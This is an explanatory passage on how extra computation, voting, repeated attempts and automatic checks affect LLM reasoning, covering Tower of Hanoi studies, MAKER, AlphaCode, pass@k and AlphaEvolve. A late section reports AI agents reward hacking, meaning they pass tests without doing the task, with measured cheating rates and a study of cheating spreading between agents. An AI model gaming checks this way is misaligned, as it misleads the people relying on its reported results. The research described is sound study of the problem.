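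Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to be on the middle peg. Once it has moved, they have to move again, onto the largest disk. Solving the puzzle with n disks therefore takes twice as many moves as with n − 1 disks, plus one, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

Someone who knows the trick doesn't have to search at all. With an even number of disks, the player alternates between two kinds of move:

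- Move the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first.
- Make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With an odd number of disks, the smallest disk goes round in the other direction.

### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

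They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

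The reasoning models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the collapse, although most were well below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how well these models can use extra computation.

The researchers added pseudocode to the prompt for two of the puzzles, but the models still failed at about the same sizes. This result is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the pseudocode described a backtracking search that tries each piece in turn, so the model still had to find out which moves worked.

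Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the results as further evidence that reasoning models can't reliably go beyond what they saw in training. The details don't fit the constant error rate in LeCun's formula, though the results seem to support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With eight disks, its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. An error rate of 1.5% per move would put the typical first error there, but at that rate the model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 63% of the time. The model also sometimes went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. So its error rate per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle.

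### The replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper makes three main objections.

**Output limits.** A complete list of moves may not fit within a model's token limit. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve disks but not thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen replies that models cut long answers short, and cites one that wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may partly explain why the chains got shorter, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves that the simulator found early in the solutions.

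River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the original study mistakenly counted every failure on these puzzles against the models. The current version of the paper leaves them out. The error has little effect on the overall result, because most of the models failed even with three pairs, which takes just 11 crossings.

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for fifteen disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the code for such a famous puzzle is probably in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

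In practice, anyone who needs the moves is better off asking for the program. But carrying out steps reliably still matters for tasks that can't be reduced to a short program. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group found similar failures, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not that counts as reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether choosing tokens at random caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% under random sampling. Randomness was therefore not the cause, and may even have helped.

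### Whether newer models still fail

Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who blamed Apple's results on a quirk of older models, told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no data, and there seems to be no published test of GPT-5.5 or any later OpenAI model on the Tower of Hanoi.

The nearest tests used slightly older models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. They report that accuracy still fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a model carrying out a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse is a sign of pattern matching.

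This inference doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the correct procedure with a constant error rate of 0.1% per move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. This decline would also look like a collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks.

Bohnet and colleagues provide better evidence that the fall in effort is not universal. They found that the number of reasoning tokens Gemini 3 Pro used in Blocksworld rose in proportion to the plan's complexity. This result and the long valid plans in the competition test make Bubeck's claim plausible, but somebody still needs to rerun Apple's experiment on current models.

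### Errors that build up

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) argues that small inaccuracies in attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens, cause a model to fail even when it has been given the procedure. Each step in the Tower of Hanoi depends on only a few earlier tokens, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These errors add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

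Their formula for accuracy a on a task of length c is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right),$$

where r measures the noise per token, q is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong, and γ is the incomplete gamma function (Γ is the complete one). For q = 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, for r = 0.00001, with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 300 steps.

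| Length of task | Errors that build up | Constant error rate of 0.133% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 300 | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 26% |

Accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops quickly, similar to what Apple observed. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say that a formula like LeCun's, which assumes independent errors, doesn't fit the data well.

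The model had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that it couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt included a rule for finding which disk moves at each step. The position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank, starting from the smallest. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in line with the formula.

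A curve with two adjustable parameters can match many kinds of decline, so a good fit doesn't prove the explanation right. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, though it worked once the prompt imposed a fixed method. Stronger evidence is that the explanation led to a way of reducing errors. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with its place, to make the right digit easier for attention to find, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the labels.

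Their account also suggests an advantage of text over the abstract representations that LeCun prefers. Each time a model picks a token, it rounds its internal vector to the nearest of a limited set of options, which removes any error too small to change the choice. A model that reasons in vectors carries those small errors forward.

### MAKER: a vote on every move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and corrected errors after every move. Their system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with twenty disks. It never asks the model for more than one move at a time:

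1. A program gives the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other, and passes the winning position on to the next step.

Each call starts afresh, so the text never gets long enough for errors to build up. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

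$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

The table shows the effect for p = 99%, assuming that errors are independent.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Each step needs about k / (2p − 1) answers to reach a lead of k, or just over four when k = 4. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to s ln s. In this example, raising the lead from four to five is enough for about 99 times as many steps.

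Voting after every step requires far less generation than choosing among complete solutions. LeCun told Fridman that generating many answers and selecting the best is "incredibly wasteful", and the arithmetic supports this for complete solutions. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model would have to write about 23,000 solutions of 1,000 steps to get a correct one, and would then need a way to identify it. Voting on each step with k = 3 takes about 3,060 single-step answers and gets all 1,000 steps right 99.9% of the time.

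For the full run, the researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a model without reasoning training, because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they tried. About 1 in 1,000 of its normal-length answers was wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by preventing repeated mistakes. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, and these errors tended to occur on the same steps. Even so, one step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

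MAKER had no program to judge whether a move was correct, only one that checked the answer's format and that each position contained every disk exactly once. This counts against the prediction that extra candidates help only where an exact check can identify the correct ones. Agreement between answers can replace such a check if the model is right more often than not at every step and its mistakes are mostly independent.

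### When the model keeps making the same mistake

Voting makes errors more likely on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, the right answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a three-vote lead, and under 2% of the time when it requires a ten-vote lead.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, much as MAKER does. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step they measured. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With voting, it completed 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13. GPT-5.2 completed 96% with 16 pieces of each colour but none with 15, so its failure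 with 15 was not due to the length of the solution.

Their method, LEAD, looks further ahead when the answers to a step disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the program takes its votes from these longer answers. A wrong move may cause a contradiction a few moves later, so the model may detect the mistake. With LEAD, o4-mini completed 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, and GPT-5.2 completed all of those with 15. Different models had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might work better than repeated votes by one.

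### Following a procedure and finding a plan

MAKER's million moves show that errors need not compound if something corrects them along the way, but they provide little evidence about planning, because the researchers wrote the strategy into the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights" from "execution" and say they tested only execution. In a small further experiment, the model also had to decide how to split up the task. It multiplied six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, but the way to split up such a multiplication is well known.

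Apple's results also suggest that the two abilities are separate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but typically made only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had probably seen few solutions to copy. Under LeCun's formula, which depends only on the number of steps, the shorter puzzle should be easier.

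Voting can't easily produce a plan if the model doesn't have one. In Sokoban, for example, if most of the model's answers choose a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable, voting selects that push.

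## Programming problems: many attempts, filtered by running tests

Voting can only select the answer a model gives most often, whereas running programs can reveal a correct one even if it appears once in thousands of attempts. This is why LeCun makes an exception for code. But passing a few tests doesn't prove a program correct, and the quality of the tests limits the benefit of further attempts.

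### A contest problem and its tests

In a programming contest, competitors get a problem in words with a few worked examples. They write a program and submit it to a server, which runs it on hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, reproduce a problem called Backspace from the contest website Codeforces. Someone types a string s one letter at a time, but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program has to decide whether the result can be a second string, t. The problem comes with four examples:

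| s | t | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | yes |
| ababa | bb | no |
| aaa | aaaa | no |
| aababa | ababa | yes |

The second example shows that t can appear in s with some letters left out and still be impossible to type. Leaving letters out of ababa can give bb, but pressing Backspace in place of the middle a also deletes the b before it.

Another guess, that s has to end with t, fits all four examples but is wrong. If s is abc and t is a, typing a and b and then pressing Backspace instead of c leaves a. If the four examples were the only tests, a program based on this guess would be a false positive.

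A correct program can compare the two strings from the end. When the letters match, it moves one letter back in both. When they don't, it skips two letters of s, because a Backspace replaces one and deletes the other.

### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote a correct program for Backspace using this method. Its largest model had 41 billion parameters and had trained on public code and about 13,000 contest problems. It predates reasoning models and wrote each program without a chain of thought. The system relied on a very large number of attempts:

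1. The model writes up to a million programs for a problem, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts contain random topic labels and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.
2. The system runs every program on the examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail, which removes about 99% of them.
3. A second model writes new test inputs, without answers. The system runs the remaining programs on these inputs and groups the ones that behave identically.
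4. The system submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

Grouping the programs that have passed the examples by their behavior is a kind of vote. The largest groups are the most promising because correct programs usually behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. In Backspace, the input "abc, a" would separate the programs that look for t at the end of s from the correct ones, even without the right answer to compare against.

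AlphaCode solved 21.0% of 117 new problems when it generated 1,000 programs for each, and 34.2% when it generated a million. When Li and colleagues skipped the filtering and submitted ten of the programs at random, generating more programs made no difference. On about one problem in ten, none of the million programs passed even the example tests.

In ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%. No earlier system had come near that level. LeCun describes generate-and-select as a very primitive form of search, which fits AlphaCode well because a failed program did not influence the next one.

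### Measuring coverage

Researchers also call coverage pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. One could measure it by making k attempts at each problem and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. A better method is to make a larger number of attempts, N, and calculate how often k of them, chosen at random, would include a correct one. If Cᵢ of the N attempts at problem i are correct, the estimate for a set of M problems is

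$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of possible choices of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. Suppose two of ten attempts at a problem are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator above, shows that putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives results that are too low on average. For the observed rate of 20%, this shortcut gives 67%. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, so its true coverage with two attempts is 75%. If researchers make only two attempts, they see no successes a quarter of the time, one half the time and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut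 gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages the correct 75%.

### 250 attempts at real bugs

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real bug reports and other issues from open-source Python projects. Projects in the full benchmark average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code (*SWE-bench*, 2023). The Lite problems are more self-contained, and each requires changes to only one file.

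The researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, with software that let it look through a project and edit files. Each attempt was a complete session, averaging 9.9 steps. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and solved 56% at least once when given 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

Repeated attempts by a weaker model could also cost less than a single attempt by a better one. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80. With the same software, a single attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

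But coverage grew slowly because, as in the Game of 24, some problems were much easier for the model than others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the same attempts and found that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k⁻⁰·¹². At that rate, making ten times as many attempts solves only about 24% of the remaining problems, and solving half of them takes about 320 times as many attempts.

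The 56% also depends on having the right tests. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the project's tests. A programmer with a newly reported bug may not have a test that shows whether a fix is correct.

### Choosing among the attempts

Picking out the correct attempt can be hard without an automatic check to choose among them, as Brown and colleagues showed with competition mathematics problems. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts per problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share on which the system picked a correct answer, by voting or with a model trained to score answers, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the system had a correct answer available but chose a wrong one on most of the problems.

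Even a few tests can make the choice much easier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive reasoning models each write three programs for each of 100 contest problems. They then compared ways of choosing one of the three, using the same programs each time:

| Method | Correct programs out of 500 |
|---|---:|
| One attempt, with no choice to make | 419 |
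| The model reads the three programs and picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first available program if the model fails to pick one | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Most of the difference between 376 and 453 arose because the models often failed to return a usable choice, so it exaggerates how badly they judge programs. Once the system had a fallback, the difference shrank to 16 programs. Running the examples was still better, and it required no further model calls. The models could also run the examples while judging, so they had access to the same information.

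### What weak tests do

The introduction's calculation of how many accepted answers are correct also applies to tests. If each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and the tests pass all correct programs and a share f of the wrong ones, then a program that passes is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but don't make that program more likely to be correct. Suppose p and f are both 1% and the system returns the first program that passes. With up to 10 attempts, it has a 9% chance of returning a correct program and a 9% chance of returning a wrong one. With up to 100 attempts, each chance is about 43%, and with up to 1,000, each is about 50%.

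The table shows the chance that a program that passes is correct.

| Correct attempts, p | Tests pass 1% of wrong programs | Tests pass 0.1% of wrong programs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

The same tests can be adequate for an easy problem and nearly useless for a hard one. In practice nobody knows p, but a long run of failures suggests it is low. A program that passes after 500 failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first attempt.

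*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often wrong programs pass the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The study filtered programs with the original tests, then checked the accepted ones with much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

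They also examined the case where a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost up to eight, and finding no program scored zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was treated as free, and for weak models it was sometimes zero.

A small example shows why there is a best number of attempts. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 50% chance that an attempt is correct, and half are hard, with a 0.5% chance. The tests pass 1% of wrong programs, and the system submits the first program that passes, scoring one point if it is correct and losing four if it is wrong. Each attempt at an easy problem gains 0.48 points on average, and each attempt at a hard one loses 0.035. After four attempts, the system has found programs for 94% of the easy problems, so a fifth attempt would mostly go to hard ones and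 would lose more than it gained.

Stroebl and colleagues found that most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. Better tests would therefore remove much of it, so the limit applies more to checking with poor tests than to repeated attempts in general.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass a fixed check. This is compatible with their result because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 3% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but 98% of its accepted programs are correct, compared with 79% of the weak model's.

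Real tests often accept wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each of several collections and inspected one passing program per problem by hand. The program was wrong for 60% of the problems in APPS, 30% in HumanEval, and 62% in the first version of their own collection, CodeContests. They then made new tests by slightly altering existing inputs, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204 and cut the share of wrong programs to 4%, though 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit. All these programs came from a model with a billion parameters, after hundreds to a million attempts at each problem, so the rates would probably be lower for a better model.

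Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known solutions to 122 CodeContests problems and found that the tests for 35 of the problems rejected at least one of these solutions. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. When tests wrongly reject a program, the system usually just has to make more attempts. Flaky tests, which give different results for the same program, are harder to deal with. They affected 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems. With enough attempts, a program that passes only sometimes is likely to pass by chance.

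### Running the code, reading the error and revising

AlphaCode used a test result only to decide whether to keep a program. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, also uses the result to decide what to write next. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error message or the wrong output, and changes the program.

In Backspace, an agent might start with the program that checks whether t can be made by leaving letters out of s. It runs the program on the second example and gets "yes" instead of "no". By working through that example, the agent can discover that each Backspace removes two letters from s, and then rewrite the comparison.

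Revision can save many attempts if the errors show where the fault is. If a program has five parts and the model gets each one right half the time, an independent attempt gets all five right about once in 32 tries. An agent that can keep the working parts and rewrite only the others needs about four rounds on average. MAKER benefited similarly from correcting each move separately instead of choosing among complete solutions. Real error messages are seldom so precise, and fixing one part can break another.

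Yang and colleagues describe this trade-off with a simple formula. If a share p of first answers is correct, revision fixes a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the correct ones, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d.$$

Revision improves accuracy only if p, the share of answers that were correct before revision, is below r / (r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it fixes and d is the share of correct answers it spoils. For example, if r is 20% and d is 5%, revision raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65% but lowers it from 90% to 87.5%.

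Two of the models criticized and revised their contest programs once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 99 correct programs to 98, and Qwen3-Next stayed at 76. The models could already run the public examples before giving their first answer, so the extra round probably added little beyond each model's own assessment of its work. The result therefore isn't evidence against learning from test results. GPT-4's criticism of its own answers had not helped in the Game of 24 either.

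When an agent revises a program until it passes a set of tests, those tests are no longer independent evidence that the program is correct. The agent may have fixed the fault, or it may have changed only the behaviour that the tests cover. Programming contests avoid this problem by keeping the final tests hidden. AlphaEvolve, the subject of the next section, revises programs that already work to try to raise a numerical score.

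Running code also reduces an agent's need to predict consequences, because the agent can try a program and see what it does. Success at programming is therefore weaker evidence against LeCun's view of prediction than the long plans that models wrote without any feedback. Trying programs is safe because a failed one usually wastes only a little computing time.

### Contests and longer tasks in late 2026

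Models no longer need the million attempts that AlphaCode made at each problem. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 problems from the contest website AtCoder with one answer each, at about 1.3 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93. The problems came from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But reasoning training has also taught the models to do much of the trial and error within a single chain of thought.

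Extra attempts still help weaker models. When each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more examples, GLM-5 solved 81 problems instead of 66, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 97 instead of 91. However, two attempts by GLM-5 cost about 21 cents per problem, and one attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was both cheaper and more accurate. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that a better model could match a weaker one with far fewer attempts.

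Longer tasks remain harder. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent does programming and other technical work through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43% of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 10%, and the other four models completed none. Thirty tasks are too few to rank the models precisely, but the scores are far below those on the contest problems. A contest problem specifies exactly what the program must do and includes examples, whereas an agent on a longer task also has to explore an unfamiliar system that its own actions change.

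### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far, f has stood for wrong programs that pass by accident. An agent may also pass the checks in a way that defeats their purpose, which is a form of reward hacking. Stroebl and colleagues warned that training against imperfect tests could teach models to exploit their weaknesses.

The rates vary enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, not all of them about programming:

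| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%. The rates come from situations that Gray Swan designed, so they don't measure how often the models cheat in everyday use.

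Cheating is also hard to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can miss it. The benchmark builds known opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when a system makes many attempts. Suppose an agent can't solve a problem but passes the tests by cheating in 0.8% of independent runs. Over 250 runs, the chance that at least one cheat passes is 1 − 0.992²⁵⁰, or about 87%. If the system keeps whatever passes, it will probably return a cheat.

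Agents that see each other's work aren't independent, which can make the problem worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Sharing earlier attempts can therefore spread cheating as well as help agents learn from one another's failures.

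## AlphaEvolve: improving programs against an automatic score

Many tasks have no natural pass mark. Someone packing circles into a square can always try for a slightly tighter packing, and a data centre can always waste a little less memory. A program can often still score attempts at these tasks, so a search can build on the better of two imperfect attempts.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model then rewrites the better ones further. This process is called evolutionary search because it resembles mutation and selection.

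### FunSearch and the cap set problem

AlphaEvolve grew out of an earlier system, FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. With two digits there are nine strings, and the largest cap sets contain four of them, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00 + 01 + 02 gives 0 in the first position and 3, which counts as 0, in the second.

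Nobody knows the largest possible size for more than six digits. There are 6,561 strings of eight digits, so a computer can't try every collection, but it can check any given one quickly.

The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the strings in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't break the rule. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. If every string has the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it collects the 2⁸ = 256 strings that contain no 2. The score is the number of strings collected, so a function that collects 257 is an improvement.

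FunSearch found a function that collects 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. It used about a million samples from Codey, a fairly weak model with no special training on the problem. The low success rate did little harm because the check was exact and took little computation.

The result was also short, readable code. In a related part of the work, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that one of the functions treated certain groups of digits symmetrically, and they raised the bound to 2.2202 by restricting the search to symmetrical solutions. Most of the gain therefore came after people had read the code and narrowed the search. The best upper bound is still 2.756.

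### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, partly because it uses much stronger models.

One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple starting program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and squeeze a small one into a gap, for a score of about 2.541. A cycle then goes like this:

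1. The software draws a parent program from an archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with the problem description and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes an edit, marking which lines to remove and what to put in their place. It might replace the fixed grid with a routine that adjusts the centres and radii.
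4. The evaluator runs the edited program. If any circles overlap or stick out of the square, the packing is invalid. Otherwise the score is the sum of the radii.
5. The software stores the new program and its score in the archive, where it may become a parent in a later cycle.

Always choosing the highest-scoring parent could leave the search stuck. The grid might be easy to improve up to a certain point, after which further improvement requires starting from a different layout that scores worse at first. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps variety in two ways. It sorts programs by features such as their length and keeps the best of each type, even if its score is low overall. It also divides the archive into "islands" that develop separately. In FunSearch, the software periodically emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a good program from one of the remaining islands.

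Evaluation can take most of the computing time, so users can set up a cascade, in which a program must do well on a quick test before it gets a slower one. They can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity. These grades can guide the search but don't certify the result, like CORE's uncertified guesses in the Game of 24.

For most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for a solution instead of constructing one directly. The program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, so one slow call to a language model can lead to millions of fast numerical trials. As in Thought of Search, the model writes the code that searches, and most of the candidate solutions never appear as text. But AlphaEvolve also searches through programs, which are text, so it only partly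 supports LeCun's view that text is the wrong medium.

AlphaEvolve's best packing scored 2.6358, compared with a previous record of 2.6340.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven, though it needs more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

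Schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work when the entries are themselves blocks. The new one does, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, a program would apply the scheme recursively, five levels deep, and would need about 10% fewer multiplications, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90.

The number of multiplications is a poor guide for a search, since most edits leave it unchanged. Novikov and colleagues therefore also scored each program by how often it reached its lowest count from different random starting points. A program that reached 49 on half of its attempts scored better than one that did so only once. Since numerical methods give approximate values such as 0.4998, the evaluator rounded them to the nearest whole or half number and checked whether the scheme was exactly right. The program that found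 the 48-multiplication scheme came from 15 successive edits to a standard algorithm.

AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, and the previous record was 592.

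### Engineering at Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, with different precautions in each case to keep a better score from coming at the expense of correct results:

- **Assigning jobs to machines.** A new rule for ranking machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable, so it can't send a job to one that is unable to run it.
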